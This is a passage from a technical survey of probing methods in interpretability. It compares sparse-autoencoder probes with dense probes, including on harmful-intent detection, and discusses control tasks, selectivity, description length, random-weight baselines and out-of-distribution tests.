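If $w$ lies mostly in a subspace that the SAE failed to learn, most of the score comes from the last term, which no latent can supply. So the SAE could realistically be missing a concept at the layer where the DeepMind team worked. But Engels and colleagues did not look for harmful intent or any other particular concept in the error. A probe could equally well read punctuation or pieces of several unrelated features from it.

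### 113 datasets and a fair baseline

A single task may happen to suit one method, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These include whether an athlete plays basketball, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. A language model probably doesn't have a single variable for whether a headline made the front page. A probe that succeeds on a label like this probably combines features such as topic, length and style.

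They tested whether SAE probes add anything for someone who already has good alternatives. For each dataset, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks, chose the one with the best validation AUROC, and recorded its test AUROC. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the classes, from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents.

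With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe won on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test AUROC went down slightly. On balance, then, the validation wins did not carry over to test data, as one would expect if many of them were luck. SAE probes gave no average gain under harder conditions either, when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped some of the labels. On eight datasets with shifted test data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression, in one case because a latent for "living room" responded only to the English phrase.

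The size of the dictionary made little difference, even though the largest had about sixty times as many latents as the smallest. If most of the gap came from concepts missing from small dictionaries, larger ones should have helped more. This argument is only moderately strong, because larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely, which can cancel the gain when $k$ stays fixed. Using more latents did help, as did less sparse SAEs.

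The researchers ran these comparisons at layer 20, where the ordinary classifiers did best. That choice may slightly favor dense probes. A model might represent a concept with one clean feature at layer 12 and leave only weak traces of it at layer 20. A dense probe can add up those traces, but a probe with 16 latents may not be able to.

Kantamneni and colleagues also traced how an unfair baseline can create an apparent result. A team at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. That team took each latent's largest value anywhere in the prompt, not its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the dense probes in this contest still saw only the last token. Taking each coordinate's largest value doesn't help them much, since a single coordinate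 usually has no meaning of its own. The researchers therefore built a dense probe that learns which tokens to read:

$$s = \sum_t a_t \, v^\top x_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q^\top x_t}}{\sum_{r} e^{q^\top x_r}}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ determines what the probe reads from it. When the comparison included this probe and both sides could choose between last-token and whole-prompt methods, the SAE share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from access to more tokens.

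Searching for latents only at the last token can also produce a false null. Suppose a latent for sarcasm fires on a sarcastic phrase in the middle of a prompt but is inactive at the last token. The search will miss it, while a dense probe on the last token may still detect weak information about the sarcasm carried over from earlier tokens. The researcher would then report that the dictionary lacks a sarcasm latent when it has one.

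Other groups have reported better results for SAE-based classifiers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, compares these results with those of Kantamneni and colleagues and concludes that they need not conflict, because the experiments differ in their latents, classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens (pooling). It also warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling.

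### Concepts from the dictionary's own labels

In most comparisons a human picks the concept, and the dictionary may not have a latent for it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) instead took its concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. Every concept therefore had a latent in the dictionary, assuming the descriptions are accurate.

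For each concept, a language model wrote responses that expressed it, and 144 examples served for training. The test set had about 72 examples, some of them deliberately difficult: they used a word related to the concept in a different sense. These are the average AUROCs over the four layers for some of the methods:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the average positive and negative activation | 0.942 |
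| Dense probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| Best latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without any activations | 0.914 |
| Latent whose description names the concept | 0.695 |

The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers chose the latent. Choosing it by its description gives an AUROC of 0.695, which might suggest that the dictionary barely covers the concept. But a search with labelled examples usually finds a latent that does almost as well as the dense probe. Wu and colleagues attribute the low figure at least partly to the descriptions, which a language model writes and which tend to name particular words instead of broader ideas.

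Kantamneni and colleagues found another example of this problem. A latent described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" had an AUROC of 0.989 for classifying whether a place is in Italy, and it does seem to respond to Italian things. A researcher who read only the descriptions would have recorded a null result for a concept that this latent classifies almost perfectly.

The classifier in the word-count row scores 0.914 without seeing any activations, so most of the dense probe's success requires only a record of which words occur. Wu and colleagues note that the word-count classifier exploits statistical biases in machine-written text. Such biases may come partly from how they built the training set. A separate language model wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model wrote the negative ones, so a probe could do well in training by telling the two writers apart. This would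 help less on the difficult test examples, because the separate model wrote those too.

### Comparisons from 2026

Newer dictionaries have narrowed the gap with dense probes on some benchmarks but barely changed it on others. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beats earlier SAEs on the sparse-probing tasks in SAEBench, a standard suite of SAE tests, but is only marginally better on the 113 datasets.

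The choice of labels explains part of this. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran both sets of tasks on one Gemma Scope SAE. Going from one latent to five raised average accuracy from 0.722 to 0.852 on SAEBench's five original probing datasets, but only from 0.763 to 0.800 on the 113 datasets. A researcher could conclude from the five datasets that a few latents capture most concepts, and from the 113 that they often don't. Chanin found the larger collection the most reliable of the SAE benchmarks audited, though it still had trouble distinguishing variants of one SAE design.

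The gap also depends on how one computes the latents. An SAE's encoder calculates all of them in one step. Classical sparse coding instead solves a small optimisation problem for each activation, looking for the sparse list $h$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1,$$

where $W$ is a dictionary and the last term charges for the total size of the entries. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compared the two on eight text classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, giving the classifier access to all the latents. The average accuracy was 95.62% for a dense probe on the activations, 94.63% for an SAE and 95.79% for sparse coding with its own learned dictionary of the same size. So the SAE's one-point deficit was no sign that the information resists a sparse description. A different way of learning the dictionary and computing its entries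 removed the deficit without any change to the model.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that an activation can contain more than a dense probe can read from it. If a model packs more concepts into an activation than the activation has dimensions, each concept can have its own direction and still be hard to read out linearly, because the others interfere. They estimate that with a million concepts, of which a hundred are active at a time, a linear readout would need about 20,000 dimensions, while a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity would need about 920. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, which is between the two, so in principle a good sparse method could recover concepts that dense probes miss.

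A good k-sparse result doesn't show that the dictionary found the model's own variables. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values during training. Probes on five latents scored only 3–8% lower with the frozen versions. If partly random dictionaries can support nearly as good a probe, then success with a few latents, like a dense probe's success, is weak evidence about what the model represents.

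*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examines a network that represents each event in a neutrino detector's data with 256 numbers. A linear probe predicted the size of the error in an estimate of a particle's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single dictionary latent passed the validation criteria for this task. The paper attributes the difference to the two tools' different aims, not to a concept missing from the dictionary.

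### Cues that turned up along the way

The dictionaries did help find faults in the data. In an early version of the harmful-intent study, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues found that only Alpaca contained questions and that every harmful prompt was an instruction. A dense probe on those data could have reached a high AUROC partly by using punctuation. The team also found and removed formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, before running the comparison.

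The final comparison is less independent than it looks because the researchers used an SAE to help clean the dense probe's training data. They acknowledge that without this cleaning, the probe would presumably have learned the same cues and transferred less well.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. A latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI-written texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones were more likely to end in a space. Another latent, which responds to strings of numbers, predicted with an AUROC of 0.78 whether a headline dated from Barack Obama's presidency, though such strings have no obvious connection to Obama.

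Dense probes can also reveal such cues. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their dense probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that its highest scores were mostly on punctuation. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with dense probes alone, though they accepted that other methods could probably have found them. SAEs still have a practical advantage because a dictionary lists candidate cues separately, while a dense probe combines them into one score, in which a strong cue can hide a weaker one.

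Labels can be wrong as well as confounded. CoLA is a collection of sentences that linguists marked as grammatical or not. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical text and predicts CoLA's labels with a mediocre AUROC of 0.76. Many of its apparent errors were sentences that CoLA marks as correct but that contain real grammatical mistakes. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression on the activations could also identify sentences with suspect labels, so finding the labeling errors did not require an SAE either.

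But on the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent agreed with the vote most often, the 128-latent probe less often, and the dense probe least. The dense probe had learned more of the dataset's mistakes. If the vote is right, the single latent tracked grammaticality better on these sentences, even though it fitted the labels worse. A probe can therefore have a higher AUROC on noisy labels and still track the concept less closely.

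### The dispute over what the gap means

Smith and colleagues offered four hypotheses for why sparse probes had failed to match the dense probe on harmful intent, and guessed that several were true at once:

- Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would not yield a good sparse probe.
- It may be a simple function of a few concepts that the SAE has learned badly.
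- Some of the directions it depends on may be absent from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent spurious cues just as well as the real signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real signal.

Only the hypotheses about badly learned concepts and absent directions attribute the result to a fault in the dictionary. The hypothesis about spurious cues could be true even with a perfect dictionary, and it undermines the team's original reason for expecting sparse probes to transfer well. The team saw two ways to interpret the hypothesis that harmful intent is a complicated function. Either SAEs are the wrong tool for concepts people care about, or harmful intent is a fuzzy notion that reflects the values of whoever wrote the labels. They found the second interpretation hard to reconcile with a dense probe that scored 0.999 on prompts from other collections. That objection is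 fair, but collections of harmful prompts may well share a fuzzy boundary if their makers think alike.

Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, took a firmer position in an exchange with Marks. Nanda would have been content if SAE probes had performed nearly as well as dense probes. Nanda thought a large gap implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept in the model or because the SAEs are bad. The distinction may not matter to a practitioner, since the SAEs failed at a useful task in both cases, but it matters a great deal to the question of what the model represents, because the null result is correct if the model has no such concept.

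Marks doubted that even a perfect dictionary would make sparse probes generalise substantially better than dense ones. On this view, the experiment tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the dictionary is. The earlier example with five harmful topics supports part of this argument, because a probe with three latents reaches an AUROC of only 0.8 even though the dictionary contains everything the model represents. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may rely on.

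This objection applies to the k-sparse results but not to the reconstruction test. A perfect dictionary would reproduce the activation exactly, so a dense probe on the reconstruction would lose nothing. The OOD loss of 0.048 is therefore evidence of a flaw in the SAE, and Marks accepted that poor reconstruction is a real limitation of SAEs. A large gap can also occur without unnatural labels. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations, dense probes clearly outperform the best SAE even though every label is a single feature that the researchers built into the activations.

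Both sides considered SAEs more promising as a source of hypotheses than as classifiers for concepts someone has already named. *Position* (2025) makes the same distinction, recommending SAEs for discovering unknown concepts and noting that the main negative results concern concepts that researchers specified in advance.

A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues suggested another way a dense probe could outperform a good dictionary. The model may have a variable for something close to harmful intent, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent", and the SAE may have learned that variable correctly. Suppose the resulting latent agrees with the human labels on 98% of harmful prompts and 98% of harmless ones. As a yes-or-no score, it then has an AUROC of 0.98. A dense probe trained on the human labels can use other features to correct the remaining cases and reach 1.0. The probe would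 match the dataset better because it departs from the model's own variable, so the latent would be the better guide to what the model represents.

Chanin gives a simpler example of such a mismatch. A person thinks of "the letter L" as one thing, but a model might have one feature for the capital and another for the lower-case letter. The human concept would then be a combination of two model features, and no single latent should match it.

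If the model's concept of harm agreed with the human one on 98% of examples, the commenter's proposal wouldn't explain why the best single latents in the DeepMind study failed to fit the training set. The two concepts would have to differ considerably more. For a different experiment, the commenter proposed using the activations partway through a prompt to predict something the model will do, such as refuse. The labels would then come from the model's behaviour instead of a human definition of harm. A dense probe could still outperform a single latent by adding up several unrelated causes of refusal, but it would no longer gain by correcting the model's concept of harm to match the human one.

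## Control tasks, selectivity and untrained networks

A dense probe's score depends on the model, the probe and the data. Researchers can separate their contributions by replacing one of them and retraining the probe. They have replaced the real labels with random ones, the activations with word counts, and the trained model with one with random weights. If the score barely changes, the probe's success did not depend on what they replaced.

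### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a classifier gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The model was ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers on top of a layer of word embeddings. The text came from the Penn Treebank, which has about 40,000 tagged training sentences. The method has four steps:

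1. Train a probe to predict the real tags from the activations at one layer, and record its accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Draw a random tag for every distinct word, keeping each tag about as common as it is in the real data. If "run" draws the adverb tag, every occurrence of "run" counts as an adverb, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags, and record its held-out accuracy.
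4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference is the selectivity.

Step 2 creates the control task. Grammar doesn't help the probe with this task, because similar words such as "run" and "walk" get unrelated tags. The probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorise that word's tag, so it can only be right about words that occurred in the training data, except by chance.

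Hewitt and Liang also tested dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word on which a given word grammatically depends. The control task gives each word one fixed target, which is either itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. They used a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of activations, instead of the linear one. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
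|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

In part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so nearly all of the extra capacity goes to memorising. The linear probe also memorises a lot, getting 71.2% of the random tags right with 45 to choose from.

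Smaller probes were more selective. Cutting the one-hidden-layer probe from 1,000 hidden units to ten raised its selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by just 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

The more flexible probe also made a different kind of mistake, often tagging "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name where the treebank has a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it picked up signs that the word was plural and signs that it was a name separately, then combined them.

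Selectivity can also change how we interpret a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech reaches 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. It also memorises more from the first layer, with 71.2% accuracy on the random tags against 65.2%, so selectivity is 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer is closer to the word embeddings, which may make it easier for a probe to identify the word and guess its usual tag. That could account for the first layer's 0.6-point lead, so the lead may not mean that this layer represents parts of speech better. The second layer's higher selectivity doesn't prove that it represents grammar better either.

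### What selectivity cannot detect

Selectivity tests whether a probe has memorised labels. A probe that reads a dataset cue or combines features can still be highly selective, because random labels are unrelated to both the cue and the concept.

Suppose a sarcasm dataset contains 1,000 stock phrases, half always sarcastic and half always sincere, and each phrase appears in many sentences. Exclamation marks end 90% of the sarcastic sentences and 10% of the sincere ones. In the control task, a coin flip decides each phrase's label. Suppose also that four models each expose only one kind of information to a linear probe, and that a sarcasm variable gives the right answer for 95% of sentences, as does a combination of praise and bad news.

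| What the activations expose | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own sarcasm variable | 95% | about 50% | about 45 |
| Praise and bad news, as separate features | 95% | about 50% | about 45 |
| Exclamation marks | 90% | about 50% | about 40 |
| The identity of each phrase | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Selectivity distinguishes the model that exposes only the identity of each phrase from the others. It doesn't distinguish the model that exposes the sarcasm variable from the one that exposes the combined features, and the model that exposes only punctuation scores slightly lower than these two.

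Real activations contain all of this information at once. The probe trained on random labels is a separate probe, so its accuracy shows how much a probe of this design could memorise from these activations, not how much the original probe did memorise. A probe with low selectivity may therefore still have found the concept. High selectivity only rules out that the probe memorised arbitrary answers. For example, words with similar embeddings often share a part of speech, so a probe can use approximate information about a word's identity to predict its real tag, and this would help much less with random tags.

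Many sentence-level datasets contain no repeated or nearly repeated sentences, so a probe trained on coin-flip labels can only guess on the test set. Selectivity is then the held-out accuracy on the real task minus 50 points, so it adds no information beyond that accuracy.

### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They treat probing as an attempt to measure the mutual information between the label $T$ and the activation $R$:

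$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but a probe's average log loss, $H_q(T \mid R)$, can't be lower than it. This gives

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Choosing probes by a criterion that favours weaker ones makes the measurement worse.

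Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves the task about as well as anything can. Memorising is also part of knowing a language, since people have to learn many words one at a time.

They accept that their argument implies a perfect probe would measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about the model, because activations normally retain all the information in the text. They also concede that researchers who prefer simple probes may be asking how easy the information is to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of that ease. This concession matters more than their objection when the question is whether a model has a variable for sarcasm. Limiting the probe's capacity is a crude way to test how easy the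 extraction is.

They propose a different control, which replaces the activation with something less informative, $c(R)$, and measures the gain:

$$G = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

One study compared multilingual BERT, a language model whose activations depend on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish its gain was −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's activation determines the word and so its fastText vector. Imperfect probes can therefore distort this measure as well.

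Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction with the same mathematics. A probe's log loss splits into

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the best possible predictions $p$. A low loss can come from an informative activation or from a probe that has fitted the task well, so it does make sense to ask which. They also show that the errors of the two controls differ only by terms they consider irrelevant, provided that both controls use log loss and the randomisation is ideal.

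In practice the two criteria agree less closely. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. These correlations are weak, so ranking probes by one criterion reveals little about their ranking by the other. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and log loss within a single criterion gives similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18, but those are weak too.

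### Measuring the effort instead of the score

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the random tags but changed the measure. They measured how many bits a sender who has the activations and the labels needs to transmit all the labels to a receiver who has only the activations.

In the version that is easiest to run, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Both people train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. With $K$ possible labels and $t_i$ labels sent after block $i$, the total length is

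$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels and $S$ is the number of blocks. If a few examples reveal the rule, later labels cost very little. If there is no rule, each new word is expensive when it first appears.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The code lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. At the embedding layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe designs at that layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. With code length, researchers therefore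 don't have to search for a probe size that shows the difference.

Description length is no better than selectivity at exposing a dataset cue. If every sarcastic sentence ended in an exclamation mark and no sincere one did, a probe could learn the rule from a few examples, and the code would be very short. A subtle concept that takes the probe longer to learn would have a longer code and therefore score worse.

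### A control task that the model helps to solve

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe could be responsible for success on a control task, since no language model has learned their random tags. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) obtained a result that contradicts this. They trained artificial input vectors to put in front of the sentence, instead of attaching a classifier to GPT-2, a small language model. These vectors led GPT-2 itself to output the tag as its next token. They also ran every method on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The figures are percentages.

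| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random-weight GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| Small neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity, so by that criterion it is the method most prone to memorising. Yet on the random-weight model it barely beats the 12.58% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag. Its accuracy on the random tags also falls, from 74.48% on the trained model to 7.66% on the random-weight one. The trained model must have contributed a lot to the 74.48%, presumably by making each word easy to identify. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

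The collapse doesn't show that prompting learns nothing on its own. The artificial vectors change the computation inside the model, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random network may prevent these vectors from learning the task.

### Controls built around a suspected cue

Assigning each word a random label is a sensible control if the probe may have memorised words. If researchers suspect that it relies on a different cue, they can build a control that preserves that cue and removes everything else.

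Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for position in a text. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. For each question, they had the model write out its reasoning and saved the activation at every token. They then inserted each saved activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labeled the activation positive if the answer was right. Linear probes predicted this label on unseen questions with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

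Activations from early in the reasoning are more often positive, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along a token is. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this, and computed selectivity from AUROC instead of accuracy:

- One random label for each position, the same for every question. Probes reached 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, for mean selectivities of 0.221 and 0.197.
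- The real labels, shuffled among the activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer depend on the question. Probes reached only 0.552 and 0.532, for mean selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263.

The first control shows that the probes can decode position to some extent. The second tests more directly whether position explains the original result, and it suggests that position accounts for only a small part of it. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, although it was only 0.042 for one of Qwen's tasks.

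The same approach would detect a probe's reliance on exclamation marks in the sarcasm example. A researcher would shuffle the labels among the sentences that end in an exclamation mark, and separately among those that don't. The model that exposes only punctuation would now score 90% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would drop from 40 to 0. The model with a sarcasm variable would score 95% on the real labels and about 79% on the shuffled ones, because sarcasm and exclamation marks are still correlated. Its selectivity would be 16, the same as that of the model with separate features for praise and bad news.

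A control like this accounts for only the cue it preserves. In the reasoning experiment, some questions are probably easier than others, and almost any activation from an easy question might produce the right answer. A probe that detected easy questions would do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled labels, so it would look selective. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this.

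### Classifiers that see only the text

Researchers can also compare the probe with a text-only baseline, a simple classifier trained on the words of the input without using the model. If the two do equally well, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has computed anything about the concept, although it may have done so. Wu and colleagues' word-count baseline came within 0.03 of a dense probe's AUROC.

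Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used one in a study of how language models assign responsibility and blame. They trained probes for five factors that psychologists consider important in such judgments, including whether a person acted intentionally and had a duty to prevent the harm. On their constructed scenarios, they tested each probe on a type that was absent from its training data. Accuracy for intention and obligation approached 90% in the larger models, compared with 50% for guessing.

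Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50% in all five models. This is expected when nearly every input is new, so this control mostly guards against mistakes such as near-copies in both the training and test data. The text-only classifier, which used weighted word counts, was a harder test. The probes beat it across most layers in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, but not consistently in the two smallest models (1 and 1.5 billion parameters), where word counts may explain much of the probes' success.

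This comparison is uneven because the probes read activations from after the model had written out its reasoning, while the text-only classifier saw only the scenario. If the model had written that someone didn't know about a danger, the probe could have picked this up from the model's own words. This is less worrying because probes on the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, were slightly more accurate on average (73.8%) than those after it (71.1%).

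The strength of the text classifier matters too. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the text contains all the information in the activation, so a good enough text classifier will always match the probe. A large one may have learned to recognise sarcasm itself. A classifier limited to word counts is useful because it measures how well vocabulary alone predicts sarcasm. A probe that beats it must be using something else, such as word order or the interaction between words.

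### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has the same structure as the trained model but has learned nothing. It still passes information about the input from layer to layer, and a probe can use that information. Voita and Titov compared trained ELMo with a version that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above them. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of small neural-network probes on the embeddings and on the first layer above them.

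| Task | Embeddings only | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Dependency labels | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Phrase types | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |

For parts of speech, the random layer improves on the embeddings by about two thirds as much as the trained layer does. The random layer mixes information from neighbouring words into each activation, and the probe learns to use that information. For phrase types, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, the random layer gives only about a sixth of the trained layer's improvement, so training matters much more for phrase types than for parts of speech.

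A probe can score almost the same on two representations that give it access to different information. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on an untrained recurrent layer and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained layer and 31.4 for ELMo's. The probe on ELMo's second layer had less access to word identity, so it probably relied more on something that ELMo had learned. The small gap in accuracy therefore does not show that ELMo had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

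These baselines are strong partly because they keep the trained embeddings. When Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2's parameters, their small neural-network probe reached only 47.89% on parts of speech. "Untrained" can therefore refer to very different baselines, and a trained model's large advantage over a fully random network may come mostly from its word embeddings.

If a probe does much better on the trained model than on an untrained one, training made the label easier to read. This is evidence against the probe having memorised the labels, unless training also made the inputs easier to identify, as it seems to have done in GPT-2. The probe could still be combining other features, such as praise and bad news, which a trained model should represent better than an untrained one. It could also be using a dataset cue such as punctuation or writing style, because training may give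 the model a cleaner feature for that too.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Researchers can apply the same check to the other half of the comparison, the search for a matching latent. The partly random dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mentioned earlier, do this while keeping the trained language model. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries with 73,728 latents, in three restricted versions:

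- Frozen decoder: the directions that the latents write stay random, while the encoder learns when each latent fires.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- Frozen encoder: each latent responds to a random direction in the activation, and training can adjust only its threshold and what it writes.

In one comparison, with about 225 latents active at a time, the best single latent for each concept had a mean accuracy of 0.70 in the ordinary dictionary, 0.70 with a frozen decoder and 0.65 with a frozen encoder. Guessing would give 0.50. The paper attributes this to the size of the dictionaries, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a given concept by chance.

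Held-out data can expose a latent that matched the labels only in one sample. But a random direction may also happen to overlap with a concept's direction, and held-out data can't rule out this kind of chance because the overlap persists in new data. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 numbers, so a random direction has a typical cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction. By a rough calculation, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09.

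If a concept shifts the activation by ten standard deviations of the noise, and the noise is equal in all directions, the best random latent shifts by 0.9 standard deviations, enough to classify about 67% of examples correctly. With a shift of four standard deviations, a dense probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.998, but the best random latent would classify only about 57% of examples correctly. A random match is therefore most likely for concepts that are very easy to decode.

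Reading the texts on which a latent fires does not reliably reveal such a match. A language model described each latent from examples, and another used the description to predict where the latent would fire. These predictions were 90% accurate for the ordinary dictionary and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, predictions were more than 70% accurate for about 30% of latents.

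Even the ordinary dictionary reaches an accuracy of only 0.70, so the test may be poor at detecting what training adds. The frozen-decoder version still learns when its latents fire, so its matches aren't purely random. The paper presents the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing. Before a latent from the trained dictionary counts as a match for a particular concept, it should at least clearly beat the best latent from a frozen dictionary.

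The same paper also gives a reason for caution when no SAE latent is found for a concept. Four SAE designs were tested on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Each design explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The features each design recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. If SAEs trained on language models behave similarly, a concept that rarely appears in their training text could easily lack a latent even though the model represents it.

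## Out-of-distribution tests

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test keeps the trained probe and changes the data, whereas control tasks and untrained networks require a new probe. If most sarcastic sentences in the training set ended in exclamation marks, a researcher can collect sarcastic sentences without them and sincere sentences with them, then check whether the probe still ranks the sentences correctly. The new data must preserve the concept and break its link with the suspected cue, but many published tests do only one of these.

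### What a shift can reveal

Smith and colleagues distinguish three things a probe can learn from its training set. Noise is a pattern specific to the training examples, so it doesn't predict the label on new ones. A spurious correlation predicts the label on held-out data from the same source, but not on data from elsewhere. True signal predicts the label on both. An ordinary held-out test therefore detects reliance on noise but not on spurious correlations.

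Under this definition, whether a feature counts as true signal depends on the distribution shift. If sarcastic writers in the new data also tend to use exclamation marks, punctuation predicts the label in both datasets and so counts as true signal.

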